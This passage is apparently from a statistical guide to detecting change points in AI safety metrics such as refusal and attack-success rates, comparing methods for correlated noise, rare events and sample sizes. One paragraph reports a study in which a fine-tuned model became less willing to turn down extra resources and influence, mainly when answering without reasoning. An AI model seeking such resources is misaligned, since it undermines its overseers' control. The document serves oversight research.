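2. In each interval, look for one constant level that fits all of it. The measure of misfit is the largest distance, in standard errors, between that level and the average of any stretch of 1, 2, 4, 8 or more days (doubling each time). Choose the level that makes this misfit as small as possible.
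3. Keep the intervals whose misfit still exceeds a threshold λ, and take the shortest.
4. Search inside it for an even shorter interval that also exceeds λ, and report the result.
5. Repeat the search to the left and right until no interval exceeds λ.

If an interval contains no change, step 2 can choose its true level, so the smallest possible misfit is no larger than the misfit at that level, which consists only of noise. The analyst sets λ so that the probability of noise exceeding it anywhere in the series is at most 10%. With a probability of at least 90%, therefore, every reported interval contains a change. The proof does not require long segments, large shifts or a correct count of the changes.

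If the intervals do not overlap, there are at least as many changes as intervals, at the same confidence. No method can give a comparable upper bound without assuming a minimum size and spacing for the changes, because a series can always contain changes too small to detect.

For 120 scores and 90% confidence, λ is about 3.8. If refusals fell from 90% to 87% after day 80 and stayed there, and every score equalled its expected value, the shortest interval whose statistic exceeds λ would be 63 days long. A fall of six points with the same noise would give an interval of 16 days, from day 73 to day 88. The method just misses the 15-day dip of three points, which would have to be about 3.3 points deep to be detected. Its guarantee makes it less sensitive than the Schwarz criterion, which detects the same dip about 80% of the time.

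Some series also contain extreme scores, perhaps because most requests failed during an outage. *Robust Narrowest Significance Pursuit* (Fryzlewicz, 2021) handles them by using only whether each score lies above or below the candidate level, so an extreme score counts no more than a mild one. This version tests for changes in the median and still requires the signs of the errors to be independent from day to day.

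### Defending an alarm or following a lead

Narrowest significance pursuit suits an auditor who must justify every alarm. If a provider disputes an interval, the auditor can state the risk that at least one interval in the series is false, and the proof is simple enough to explain to a non-specialist. SMUCE supports a weaker claim. If it reports four changes with α = 10%, the auditor can say with 90% confidence that there were at least four, but not that each reported change is real. Neither method can show that a service stayed the same, because both are prone to missing changes.

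Limiting the false discovery rate does not help this auditor much. Fryzlewicz objects that such a limit allows a method to report slightly too many changes every time. With a limit of 10%, a list of 20 changes could routinely include two false ones, and the auditor would not know which two.

That trade-off may be worthwhile for a team screening for leads. If checking a lead means rerunning a few hundred prompts, two wasted checks do less harm than a missed change in safety behaviour. FDRSeg and PELT at 2 log T both suit this team. Li and colleagues compared them on series of 560 scores with 13 changes. FDRSeg found the most changes at every noise level, and about 10% of its discoveries were false. PELT came second, with almost no false discoveries. The simulated noise was independent and its level was known, so both methods would probably do worse on real evaluation scores.

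The team can also use both kinds of method, with PELT or FDRSeg to list candidate changes and narrowest significance pursuit to decide which findings to publish. Each of these error rates applies to a single series, so a team that tracks many safety metrics needs a further correction.

### How precise is the date?

For a single shift of size Δ with independent noise, a standard large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval that extends about 11σ²/Δ² days on either side of the estimated date. If refusals fall by three points and the daily noise is 2.12 points, the interval extends about six days each way. If they fall by 1.5 points, it extends 22 days.

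The formula treats the number of changes as known and uses an estimate of Δ. That estimate tends to be too large when a shift barely passes the threshold, and an estimate 62% too large would make the interval 2.6 times too short.

SMUCE produces intervals for all the changes at once. It finds the smallest number of changes that can pass its test, then collects every passing fit with that number. The interval for the second change, for example, runs from the earliest to the latest date of the second change in these fits. But the intervals can be right only if SMUCE has the right number of changes. A higher confidence level raises q, which lets simpler fits pass and makes SMUCE more likely to miss a change. Fryzlewicz cites a simulation with 1,500 scores in which SMUCE's 95% confidence sets contained the truth only 55% of the time.

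The intervals from narrowest significance pursuit do not depend on a count of changes. Each contains at least one change and may contain several. An analyst willing to assume that an interval contains only one change can estimate that change's date from the scores inside it.

Suppose an auditor examining Claude's scores from 2025 estimates that a shift occurred between August 24 and August 31, an interval that spans all three of Anthropic's late-August infrastructure changes. The cause could be any one of them, a combination, or an unannounced change in the same week. The middle of the interval is not necessarily the most likely date, and the interval does not imply that the three changes are equally likely causes.

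Two updates a few days apart can easily look like one. If two updates four days apart each lowered refusals by 1.5 points, the record would resemble a single fall of three points. Adding a second change point would improve the fit by only about 2, less than the penalty of 9.6 for a 120-day series. The auditor should report a total fall of about three points during that week and say that each update's contribution is uncertain.

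If there is good reason to think only one of two updates affected the scores, the scores from the days between them can help show which one. An average close to the old level suggests it was the later update, and an average close to the new level suggests it was the earlier one. If the scores fell by three points and the updates were four days apart, running about 540 prompts a day instead of 200 would cut the risk of picking the wrong update from 8% to 1%, assuming the noise comes only from sampling. The tester can collect those extra answers afterwards only if the provider still offers the version that ran between the two updates.

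## Methods for correlated noise

The evidence for a change weakens when errors carry over from one day to the next. In the 120-day series in which refusals dip from 90% to 87% on days 81 to 95, the best stretch has an expected contrast of 5.0 if the errors are independent. If the scores vary just as much but each error keeps half of the previous one (φ = 0.5), the long-run variance, which determines how much averages of correlated scores vary, is three times the variance of a single score. Rescaling lowers the contrast to 5.0/√3, or 2.9, which is below both the usual threshold of 3.1 and the stricter one of 4.0. The chance of passing the stricter threshold falls from 84% to about 14%. The dip would have to be 5.2 points deep, instead of 3, to restore the contrast to 5.0.

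Ignoring the correlation still gives a contrast of 5.0 but risks more false alarms. *Generalised mixed effects models for changepoint analysis of biomedical time series data* (2024) notes this as a general problem with methods not designed for correlated data.

Analysts can estimate the correlation and raise the threshold to account for it, but an undetected change distorts the estimate. Suppose refusals fall by three points halfway through a 120-day series with independent errors. Most scores in the first half lie above the overall average and most in the second half lie below it, so neighbouring scores appear correlated, at about 0.33. Estimating the long-run variance by summing the autocovariances for the first ten lags then gives a value about ten times too large. Rescaling by this estimate reduces the contrast at the true date from 7.7 to 2.4, so the analyst reports no change.

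*Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts* (2025) similarly notes that standard tests for correlation perform poorly when the level shifts. To measure the correlation, the analyst needs to know where the changes are, but finding them requires knowing the correlation. The methods below deal with this circularity in different ways.

### Estimating the noise from block averages

Dette, Schüler and Vetter (2018), in *Multiscale change point detection for dependent data*, adapt SMUCE, which looks for the fewest changes that leave only noise. Their version, DepSMUCE, estimates the long-run variance as follows:

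1. Cut the series into m blocks of k scores each. The block length grows in proportion to T^(1/3), which suggests about five days for a 120-day series.
2. Compute the average of each block, A_1 to A_m.
3. Square the differences between neighbouring averages, add them up and multiply by k/(2(m − 1)).

Averaging the scores within each block preserves the effect of their correlation, and taking differences between neighbouring averages removes the level. A change in level affects at most two of these differences. In the 120-day example, the dip affects two of the 23 differences, which raises the estimate by only 0.43 times the variance of a single score.

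But short blocks miss some of the correlation. With φ = 0.5 and no changes, blocks of five days give an average estimate of 1.85 instead of the correct 3. Blocks of ten days give 2.4, but a 120-day series has only 12 of them, so the estimate is much noisier.

For long series, DepSMUCE keeps SMUCE's limit α on the chance of reporting too many changes. Its correction for correlation can reduce power when the correlation is weak. Dette and colleagues simulated 1,000 scores with five changes and a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbours. At α = 10%, the original SMUCE found exactly five changes in 98% of runs, and DepSMUCE in 88%.

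An analyst who trusts an estimate of the long-run variance can also use it in a penalised fit, by multiplying the penalty by the same factor. With φ = 0.5, the Schwarz penalty for 120 scores rises from 9.6 to 28.7 per change. The two changes in the example improve the fit by 26.3, far less than their new combined penalty of 57.4. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, Rigaill and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which this correction worked surprisingly well for φ up to about 0.5.

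### A separate estimate for each length

Even the exact long-run variance can be wrong for short comparisons. With φ = 0.5, it is six times the noise variance of a contrast between two neighbouring days, so a threshold based on it can miss brief, large changes. When errors tend to alternate in sign, the long-run variance is instead too small for short comparisons. Suppose each day's error is a fresh random value minus 0.9 times the previous day's random value. The errors nearly cancel in long averages, so the long-run variance is only 1/181 of the variance of one score. A method that used it for comparisons of every length would treat an ordinary daily error as 13 standard deviations.

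McGonigle and Cho (2022), in *Robust multiscale estimation of time-average variance for time series segmentation*, therefore estimate the noise separately for each length, much as an analyst can set a separate threshold for each wavelet length. For comparisons with G scores on each side, the procedure is:

1. Cut the series into blocks of G scores, square the difference between each pair of neighbouring averages, and multiply it by G/2.
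2. Average the results with a formula that limits the influence of very large values, so that the few pairs containing a real change have little effect.
3. Repeat this for every possible starting day of the first block, and take the median of the estimates.

Long comparisons leave too few blocks for a reliable estimate of the noise. McGonigle and Cho therefore recommend estimating it only for comparisons of up to 2.5√T scores in total (27 for a 120-day series) and reusing the last estimate for longer ones. The estimates work with moving sums or with WBS2, the recursive version of wild binary segmentation. For WBS2, they use the same strict threshold as before, which is 4.0 for 120 scores.

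The procedure can also use a moving window of data for services whose noise changes over time. McGonigle and Cho applied this version to monthly changes in house prices in Somerset West and Taunton, England. It detected change points in 2004 and 2020 but none during the 2008–2009 financial crisis, when three other methods detected some. McGonigle and Cho attribute those detections to greater variability during the crisis, not to a shift in the average.

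### Cancelling the long-run variance

Self-normalisation avoids estimating the long-run variance. Zhao, Jiang and Shao (2021), in *Segmenting Time Series via Self-Normalization*, divide the squared contrast at a candidate date by a measure of how much the averages vary on each side of it. To compute this measure, they split the scores on each side at every possible point and add up the weighted squared differences between the averages of the two parts. If neither side contains another change, the noise in the squared contrast and the measure both scale with the long-run variance, which cancels in the ratio, so the same table of thresholds works for series with different amounts of correlation.

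But the measure stays random however long the series is, which reduces power somewhat. It also grows if one side contains another change, which shrinks the ratio. Zhao and colleagues show that this makes ordinary binary segmentation fail when it uses the ratio.

Their method, SNCP, computes the ratio over many windows around each date and keeps the largest ratio. The windows extend in steps of a fixed share of the series. In *SNSeg*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend 5% when the analyst has no information about how far apart the changes are. For a 120-day series, each step is six days, which gives 78 windows around day 80. The best windows for detecting the dip end on day 92, so they contain 12 low days and exclude the recovery. Some windows have only six scores on a side, too few to measure the noise well.

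SNCP can also look for changes in the variance, a quantile or the correlation itself. However, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that SNCP may have less power than a method such as PELT, because it searches for changes one at a time instead of choosing them all together.

### Fitting the correlation and the changes together

If each error keeps a fraction φ of the previous one, an analyst can subtract the predictable part. DeCAFS, the method that Romano and colleagues propose, chooses the levels f_t that minimise

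Σ [(X_t − f_t) − φ(X_{t−1} − f_{t−1})]² / σ_ε² + β × (number of changes),

where σ_ε² is the variance of the fresh random part of each error. This is the version for constant levels, leaving out a small term for the first day. The full version also lets the level drift by a small random amount each day, at a cost that rises with the square of the movement.

DeCAFS estimates φ from the differences between scores 1 to 15 days apart. If the errors are independent, these differences all have the same variance. If φ is 0.5, the variance of long differences is twice that of one-day differences, and most of the increase occurs within the first few days. Drift makes the variance keep rising linearly with the number of days between scores. DeCAFS estimates each variance with a median-based method, so the few differences that span a real change hardly affect it. However, it can fail to distinguish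 strong drift from strong correlation because the two can look similar.

PELT cannot minimise this total because the cost of a new segment depends on the last error in the previous one. DeCAFS handles this dependence by recording the lowest cost for every possible current level.

Joint fitting keeps some of the evidence that a larger penalty would lose. When the level falls, the previous day's error predicts none of the fall on the first day, so all of it counts as evidence. On each later day, only a fraction 1 − φ counts, because the previous day's error predicts the rest. With φ = 0.5 and all noise settings known, the two changes in the 120-day example improve the fit by 11.4, compared with 8.8 after dividing by the long-run variance. Independent errors would give 26.3, so correlation removes most of the evidence even when the model is exactly right. The Schwarz penalty for two changes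 is 19.1, so the chance of accepting the dip falls from 80% with independent errors to about 19%.

WCM.gSa, which Cho and Fryzlewicz introduced in their 2022 paper on serial dependence, allows for more complicated correlation. Its name stands for "wild contrast maximisation" and "gappy Schwarz algorithm", and it has four steps:

1. Use WBS2 to rank the candidate dates by contrast.
2. Find the five largest drops in the logarithms of the ranked contrasts. Each drop defines a model that contains every candidate above it. If the contrasts are 9.0, 7.5, 3.0, 2.8 and so on, the largest drop comes after the second candidate.
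3. Start with the model that has the most changes. In each stretch where it adds candidates to the next smaller model, fit the levels together with an autoregression, which predicts each score from up to ten previous ones. Use the Schwarz criterion to check whether the added candidates are worth keeping.
4. If they pass in every stretch, stop and report that model. Otherwise, move to the next smaller model and repeat the check.

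The gaps matter because, as the series grows, real changes should produce much larger contrasts than correlated noise does. Using the gaps also reduces the number of comparisons, each of which could introduce an error. In one of Cho and Fryzlewicz's settings, with φ = 0.5 and 15 changes, the method found exactly 15 in 98% of runs with the gap step and in 51% without it.

In step 3, the program guards against the circular problem by keeping the autoregression it fitted with the added candidates when it evaluates the model without them. A new autoregression would absorb the ignored shifts and make the smaller model look good. Cho and Fryzlewicz tested this on two kinds of series with several changes, using dates for them that were off by about five scores. With a new autoregression, the criterion favoured the true changes over no change in only 20% of runs for one kind and 1.5% for the other.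 Keeping the original autoregression raised this to at least 98.9% for both.

The default settings of WCM.gSa may need changing for a short record. By default, it requires candidate change points to be at least 20 scores apart, so it could not report both ends of the 15-day dip even if the noise were small. For a series of 142 yearly temperatures, Cho and Fryzlewicz reduced this minimum to ten and limited the autoregression to at most five previous values.

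### How the methods compare

Cho and Fryzlewicz ran each method on 1,000 simulated series per setting. They were testing their own method in settings they chose, which may favour it. The first figure in each cell below is the false alarm rate, the share of series without changes in which the method reported at least one change. The second is the share of series with changes in which it found the right number of changes. DepSMUCE and SNCP had a target false alarm rate of 5%.

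| Errors | Scores | True changes | DepSMUCE | SNCP | DeCAFS | WCM.gSa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000 | 5 | 1% / 90% | 3% / 90% | 1% / 98% | 0% / 99% |
| φ = 0.5 | 150 | 2 | 3% / 79% | 37% / 74% | 19% / 75% | 7% / 87% |
| φ = 0.5 | 2,000 | 15 | 2% / 17% | 4% / 81% | 2% / 97% | 0% / 98% |
| φ = 0.9 | 2,000 | 15 | 94% / 1% | 26% / 0% | 57% / 76% | 0% / 32% |
| Alternating in sign | 1,000 | 5 | 100% / 49% | 0% / 100% | 6% / 74% | 0% / 100% |

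The setting with 150 scores is closest to a few months of daily tests. DepSMUCE and WCM.gSa have the fewest false alarms there, while SNCP has more than seven times as many as intended. But the changes in this setting are much easier to find than the 15-day dip, because the level rises by 2.5 standard deviations and stays there for 50 scores, while the dip is 1.4 standard deviations deep.

In the last row, each error is a fresh value minus 0.9 times the previous one, as in the earlier example. DepSMUCE reported changes in every unchanging series. Cho and Fryzlewicz attribute this to an underestimate of the long-run variance, but a better estimate would not have solved the problem. WBS2 also reported changes in every unchanging series when McGonigle and Cho gave it the exact long-run variance for this kind of noise. With their separate estimates for each length, it reported changes in 5% or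 10% of the unchanging series, depending on a setting. Daily refusal rates probably seldom alternate this strongly.

Strong positive correlation is a more realistic worry, especially with frequent tests. At φ = 0.9, the long-run variance is 19 times the variance of a single score. For a series of 2,000 scores, the T^(1/3) rule gives blocks of about 13. Blocks of that length would give an average estimate of only 4.8 times the single-score variance, which helps explain why DepSMUCE reported changes in 94% of unchanging series. DeCAFS reported changes in more than half of them, even though its model describes this noise correctly. WCM.gSa reported no changes in these series, but when there were 15 real changes it found too few in half of the runs and too many in 18%. No method in the table both avoids false alarms and reliably finds the real changes.

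Someone who tests a service every hour can partly avoid this problem by averaging each day's scores. If the hourly errors have φ = 0.9, neighbouring daily averages have a correlation of only about 0.26. Averaging hides changes that last a few hours but keeps nearly all the evidence of changes that last weeks.

The comparison also included Wu and Zhou's jump test, which had performed very well in its authors' simulations. In this comparison, it reported changes in 56% of unchanging series of 1,000 independent scores, against a target of 5%. Cho and Fryzlewicz suggest the test may be sensitive to the choice of window lengths. The disagreement between the two sets of simulations is a reason to simulate unchanging series that resemble one's own data before relying on any method's stated error rate.

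McGonigle and Cho provide a second comparison, although Cho also helped to develop WCM.gSa. They confirm the problems at φ = 0.9 and add two kinds of noise that an evaluation series might well have:

- **Occasional extreme scores.** With independent errors from a distribution that produces more extreme values than the normal one, DeCAFS reported changes in 90% of unchanging series and DepSMUCE in 59%. WCM.gSa did so in 1%, and WBS2 with separate noise estimates in 1% to 4%.
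- **Correlation that changes over time.** When φ fell steadily from 0.8 to 0.2, WCM.gSa reported changes in 47% of unchanging series. WBS2 with noise estimates from a moving window did so in 13% to 18%, which is better but still well above 5%.

Correlated noise remains difficult for newer methods. *Multiple change-points detection based on U-Statistics under weak dependence* (2025) tests its method for two shifts in the average at a mild autocorrelation of 0.2. *A General U-Statistic Framework for High-Dimensional Multiple Change-Point Analysis* (2026), which searches many series at once, reports that strong correlation makes its estimated changes and error rates less accurate. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* still estimates long-run variances from differences. *A Functional Central Limit Theorem for Locally Stationary Time Series* (2026) calls estimating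 these variances delicate and uses self-normalisation instead, but its test allows for at most one change. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) builds an autoregression into a test for live monitoring.

Methods for correlated noise can give very different results on the same data. Cho and Fryzlewicz analysed about 20 years of daily nitrogen dioxide readings from Marylebone Road in London. DepSMUCE found four changes, WCM.gSa eight and DeCAFS 14, including two on consecutive days in March 2008. All three placed a change on March 18, 2020, five days before Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown. An auditor of an AI system could give more weight to a change that several methods place near the same date, although agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share assumptions.

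### Removing daily and weekly cycles

Regular cycles are easier to handle than random correlation because their timing is known. Before searching the London readings, Cho and Fryzlewicz took square roots to reduce the influence of extreme values, then subtracted the estimated effects of the season, the day of the week and public holidays. They estimated these effects with a regression, which fitted 19 numbers to 2,508 readings from 2004 to 2010, and applied the result to the whole record. The regression explained only about 11% of the variance, and the remaining readings were still correlated, so a tester who removes cycles still needs one of the methods above.

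To remove a weekly cycle from a daily refusal rate, the tester can subtract each weekday's average and add back the overall average. The weekday averages are best estimated from complete weeks, so that a change in level shifts them all about equally. In a 120-day series, each weekday has about 17 scores. If the errors are independent and the daily noise is 2.12 points, each weekday's average has a standard error of roughly half a point. Subtracting a cycle much smaller than that would add more noise than it removes.

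Hourly tests may need a separate average for each of the 168 hours in a week. Tschisgale and Wulff suggested that GPT-4o's daily rhythm differed between weekdays and weekends, and a single daily pattern would miss that difference. A year of data provides about 52 scores for each hour of the week. With a shorter record, the tester could fit a few sine waves instead.

Leaving a cycle in the data can produce many false changes. Suppose an hourly score rises and falls by one point around its average each day, with independent noise of one point. Comparing the 12 high hours with the following 12 low hours gives an expected contrast of 3.1. A year of hourly scores has 730 such switches, and about 13% of them, or roughly 90, would exceed the usual threshold of 4.3 and be falsely flagged as changes. Comparisons over whole days would be unaffected because the cycle averages out.

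Slow cycles are harder to tell apart from lasting changes. Romano and colleagues added sine waves to series with independent noise and ran DeCAFS without removing the waves. When the waves were slow and the series had no jumps, DeCAFS wrongly treated the wave as correlated errors in about half of the simulations and reported more false changes as a result. Specifying independent errors would have prevented this, but a tester seldom knows in advance that the errors are independent.

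## How small a change in a safety metric can be found

Someone planning to monitor an AI service has to choose how many prompts to send, and how often, based on the smallest shift worth finding. The contrast and its threshold determine how many evaluations are needed to detect a shift of that size.

### Sample sizes for an unknown date

Suppose that the level shifts by d, that the tester has n evaluations on each side of the change, and that their errors are independent with standard deviation σ. The expected contrast at the true date is then √(n/2) × d/σ, and noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. An expected contrast equal to the threshold λ passes it half the time. To pass more often, it has to exceed λ by a margin z, which is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. Setting √(n/2) × d/σ equal to λ + z and solving for n gives

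n = 2(λ + z)²σ² / d².

Each entry in the table is the number of evaluations that the tester needs on each side of the change. The entries assume 90% power and the stricter threshold of 4.0, which suits a search of about 120 scores. They also assume that a rate p measured on m prompts has a variance of about p(1 − p)/m, which holds if sampling causes all the noise. In the last two columns, each error keeps a share φ of the previous one, which multiplies the variance of long averages by 1.5 or 3.

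| Change in the rate | 200 prompts | 500 prompts | 2,000 prompts | 500 prompts, φ = 0.2 | 500 prompts, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 47% | 78 | 31 | 8 | 47 | 93 |
| 90% to 87% | 28 | 12 | 3 | 17 | 34 |
| 90% to 89% | 252 | 101 | 26 | 151 | 302 |
| 1% to 2% | 28 | 12 | 3 | 17 | 34 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 279 | 112 | 28 | 168 | 335 |

If attack success rises from 1% to 2% with 500 prompts per evaluation, σ² is 0.01 × 0.99/500, or 0.0000198, and d² is 0.0001, so n is 2 × 5.28² × 0.198, which rounds up to 12. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is also a doubling, but detecting it takes 112 evaluations. In both cases the tester needs about 55 successful attacks from before the change, and these take longer to accumulate when the success rate is lower.

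These two figures are somewhat too low because they use the variance at the old failure rate. When a rare failure becomes twice as common, its variance doubles too. Averaging the old and new variances raises 12 to 17 and 112 to 168. Using a fixed set of prompts can reduce the number of evaluations needed, by about half if only 50 of the 500 prompts get varying answers, as in the earlier example.

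Adding prompts to each evaluation reduces only the sampling noise. If lasting conditions such as server load give the scores a long-run variance of one squared percentage point, detecting a shift of one percentage point takes at least 56 evaluations on each side of the change, however many prompts each evaluation contains.

### Rare failures

At a success rate of 0.1%, an evaluation with 500 prompts produces half a successful attack on average. About 61% of evaluations produce none, and the normal approximation behind the formula fails. Four successes in one evaluation lie 5.0 standard deviations above the average. If the scores were normal, a result at least this high would occur less than once in a million evaluations, but it occurs about once in 580. A record of 224 evaluations with no change in the success rate has roughly a one in three chance of containing such a result, and comparing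 that evaluation with a long stretch of earlier ones gives a contrast well above 4.0.

Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem. If none of 500 attacks succeeds, the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. In the simulations of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), nominal 95% intervals for tests with 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. For the 500 failed attacks, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 0.76%.

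For change-point detection, the remedy is to replace the contrast with a statistic that uses the exact binomial likelihood. If x of a attacks succeeded before a candidate date and y of b attacks after it, the statistic is

G = √(2[ℓ(x, a) + ℓ(y, b) − ℓ(x + y, a + b)]),

where ℓ(x, a) = x log(x/a) + (a − x) log(1 − x/a), and 0 log 0 counts as zero. G measures how much better two separate rates explain the counts than a single rate does. With plenty of events it is close to the size of the ordinary contrast. After a long record at 0.1%, four successes in one evaluation give a G of 3.1 instead of a contrast of 5.0, so they no longer pass the threshold.

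*Calibrating the scan statistic* (Walther and Perry, 2020) recommends this form over a normal approximation, especially for short stretches. When the analyst knows the old rate, the chance that G exceeds a value u is at most 2exp(−u²/2), even in a small sample. *Likelihood ratio Haar variance stabilization and normalization* (Fryzlewicz, 2017) uses a signed version of G to decide which Haar coefficients to keep, so that one threshold works at both low and high rates. The method still discards the shortest comparisons, where its theory does not hold. The other searches can use likelihoods too. *Segmentation and Estimation of Change-point Models* (2016) gives the likelihood ratio for a split inside any stretch, and Frick and colleagues define SMUCE for a family of distributions that includes the binomial.

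Another option is to transform the scores so that their noise no longer depends on their level, and then use an ordinary method. For counts of rare events, the Anscombe transform replaces a count x with 2√(x + 3/8), which has a variance close to 1 when the average count is high enough. It works well for a rise from 1% to 2% with 500 prompts, where the average count goes from 5 to 10. When the average goes from 0.5 to 1, the variance of the transformed counts still rises from 0.47 to 0.72. Fryzlewicz also notes that the transform works poorly at low rates.

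For a short record, a tester can avoid large-sample approximations. *Exact Tests for Offline Changepoint Detection in Multichannel Binary and Count Data* (De and Mukherjee, 2020) describes tests that hold the total number of events fixed. If the rate never changed, every way of spreading those events over the attempts is equally likely, whatever the rate was. One version computes an exact p-value for each possible change date and compares the smallest with the smallest p-values from simulated records with the same total and no change in rate. In simulations with ten counts, the exact tests had more power than tests that rely on large-sample theory. With 50 counts, their power was similar unless the change was near one end of the record. The exact tests assume independent counts and look for a single change.

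Exact methods give a reliable false alarm rate, but the tester still has to wait for enough events. A lower cutoff for counting an attack as successful would produce more events. With the looser cutoff in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, detecting the same proportional rise would take less than a third as many evaluations. The drawback is that mild failures may become more common without a rise in severe ones.

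### Testing a date chosen in advance

If a provider announces an update, the tester can compare the scores before and after that date without searching for the change point. For a two-sided test with a 5% risk of false alarm, λ falls from 4.0 to 1.96. With 500 prompts, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes 5 evaluations on each side instead of 12, and detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes 42 instead of 112.

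Most of the extra evaluations needed to search for a change come from not knowing when it happened, and lengthening the record adds few more. Walther and Perry give thresholds of 4.14 for 1,000 scores, 4.71 for 10,000 and 5.21 for 100,000. Going from 1,000 scores to 10,000 raises the number of evaluations needed around a change by only 22%.

The lower threshold is valid only if the tester picks the date before looking at the scores. Someone who tests 20 announced dates should divide the 5% risk among them, which raises λ to 3.0 and the number of evaluations in the first case from 5 to 8.

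Sometimes there is just one run before the update and one after it. Comparing the answers question by question is then much more sensitive than comparing the two averages. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapt a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the questions on which the two versions differ:

1. Count the questions that only the old version answered correctly (b) and those that only the new version answered correctly (c).
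2. If accuracy has not changed, each of these b + c questions is equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss.
3. The p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses.

For a refusal test, b would be the number of harmful prompts that only the old version refused.

Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with an 8-bit attention cache, which stores results that the model reuses as it writes. Out of 25,282 questions, 1,241 answers changed from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points (p = 0.00002). Comparing the answers question by question gives a standard error of 0.19 points, while treating the two scores as independent would give 0.44. The test did not flag four set-ups that should not have affected accuracy, such as a rerun and a move to different processors, although 1.3% to 2.8% of the answers switched between right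 and wrong.

The paper concludes that its tests can attribute accuracy losses as small as 0.3% to real degradation. That figure comes from Llama 3.3 70B with its cache at 8-bit precision. On 20,282 questions, the model lost 453 correct answers and gained 395, so its accuracy fell by 0.29 percentage points. The p-value was 0.025, which is modest evidence because the study examined 13 altered models. Another of the study's three ways of combining the benchmarks gave a p-value of 0.076. With this many questions and changes in correctness, the test would detect a true loss of 0.3 points only about two-thirds of the time. Detecting it 90% of the time would take about 40,000 questions.

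Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions whose result is unlikely to change. On one benchmark of 12,032 questions, 5,604 gave the same result in all ten trial runs of the original model. The remaining questions still included 89% of the later disagreements for one altered model and 86% for another. This is risky for a safety test because the dropped prompts would include the plainly harmful ones that the model had always refused, where a failure would matter most.

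An evaluation series that reuses the same prompts already has most of the advantage of pairing. Repeating each question also helps. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. Under the same assumptions, no number of repeats could bring it below 6.6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Wang finds that combining pairing with averaging can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

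Many safety tests are too small to detect modest changes, even when the date of the change is known. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), the smallest shift that a test with 35 harmful requests could detect with 80% power was 11 to 23 points, depending on the model and its settings.

### Opposite movements inside an average

A precise average can still miss a change if some answers improve while others get worse. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two small open models the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points. By Cacioli's measure, answers to 306 questions improved and answers to 254 got worse. Accuracy on at least half of these questions changed by 90 points or more, for example from almost always wrong to almost always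 right. Accuracy fell in law but rose in the other three subjects. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points overall but fell in physics.

The counts are less reliable than the pattern. Cacioli borrows an index from clinical psychology that divides each question's change by a single standard error for the whole test, and counts a change as reliable if the result exceeds 1.96. Both versions answered most questions either always correctly or always incorrectly, which makes that standard error too small for the rest. An unchanged question with a 50% success rate would be counted as reliably changed about half the time by chance. Shifts of 90 points are much stronger evidence, since such a question would shift by that amount in fewer than 1 in 20,000 comparisons. The published counts of changed questions for Llama also disagree, with 591 in one place and 426 in another.

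Cacioli reports that shuffling the version labels could produce as many deteriorations as the Qwen models showed. But the shuffling appears to reverse only the direction of each change, so it cannot show whether the changes themselves are noise.

Safety scores can hide similar movements. In a preliminary run, Kaplan fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice and tested seven aspects of its behaviour. The overall score did not move, but the score for turning down extra resources and influence fell by about 18 points. A later version, trained on data that was 75% harmful, scored 30 points lower on this measure when it answered without reasoning first. When it did reason first, it scored about 1 point lower, a difference within the noise. A tester who runs only one setting, or records only the overall score, could miss a large shift.

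### Many metrics at once

Tracking each category as a separate series makes it easier to find a change concentrated in one category. Suppose a test has ten categories of 50 prompts, and the service refuses 90% of the prompts in each. If refusals fall by ten points in one category, the overall rate falls by one point, which takes 101 evaluations on each side of the change to find. Finding the drop in the affected category's own series takes 11. Searching all ten categories creates more chances of a false alarm, and dividing the false alarm risk among them raises λ to about 4.5 and the number of evaluations to 13. But if every category fell by one point, finding the change would take about 1,000 evaluations using a single category's series and still 101 using the overall rate.

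The Bonferroni correction, which divides the risk equally among the metrics, becomes very strict when there are many. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. It sorts the p-values of m metrics from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and reports the first k metrics. With ten metrics and α = 5%, it reports those with p-values of 0.001, 0.008 and 0.012 even if the other seven p-values are large, whereas the Bonferroni correction reports only the first. Its limit on the false discovery rate holds when the p-values are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. De and Mukherjee found that when a few of many series changed, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure detected the changes more often than a single test of all the series together. It also identifies which series changed.

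*evalci* (2026) applied corrections like these to a public ranking of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant.

A change may also be too small to stand out in any single series. To find it, the analyst has to combine the contrasts of several series at each candidate date. Averaging the sizes of the contrasts works when most series shift together, but it can miss a change in just one. Taking the largest can find that change, but it ignores the combined evidence when many series shift slightly.

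*Sparsified binary segmentation* adds up only the contrasts that pass a threshold. Cho and Fryzlewicz (2016) developed it in *Multiple change-point detection for high-dimensional time series via Sparsified Binary Segmentation* for changes in variance and correlation, but the same rule works for changes in the mean. In their example with 100 series and one real change, averaging the contrasts gave the wrong date, while the thresholded sum and the maximum gave the right one. When half the series changed and correlated noise produced large stray contrasts, the maximum failed but the thresholded sum still worked. However, the method cannot find a shift so small that no single series passes the threshold.

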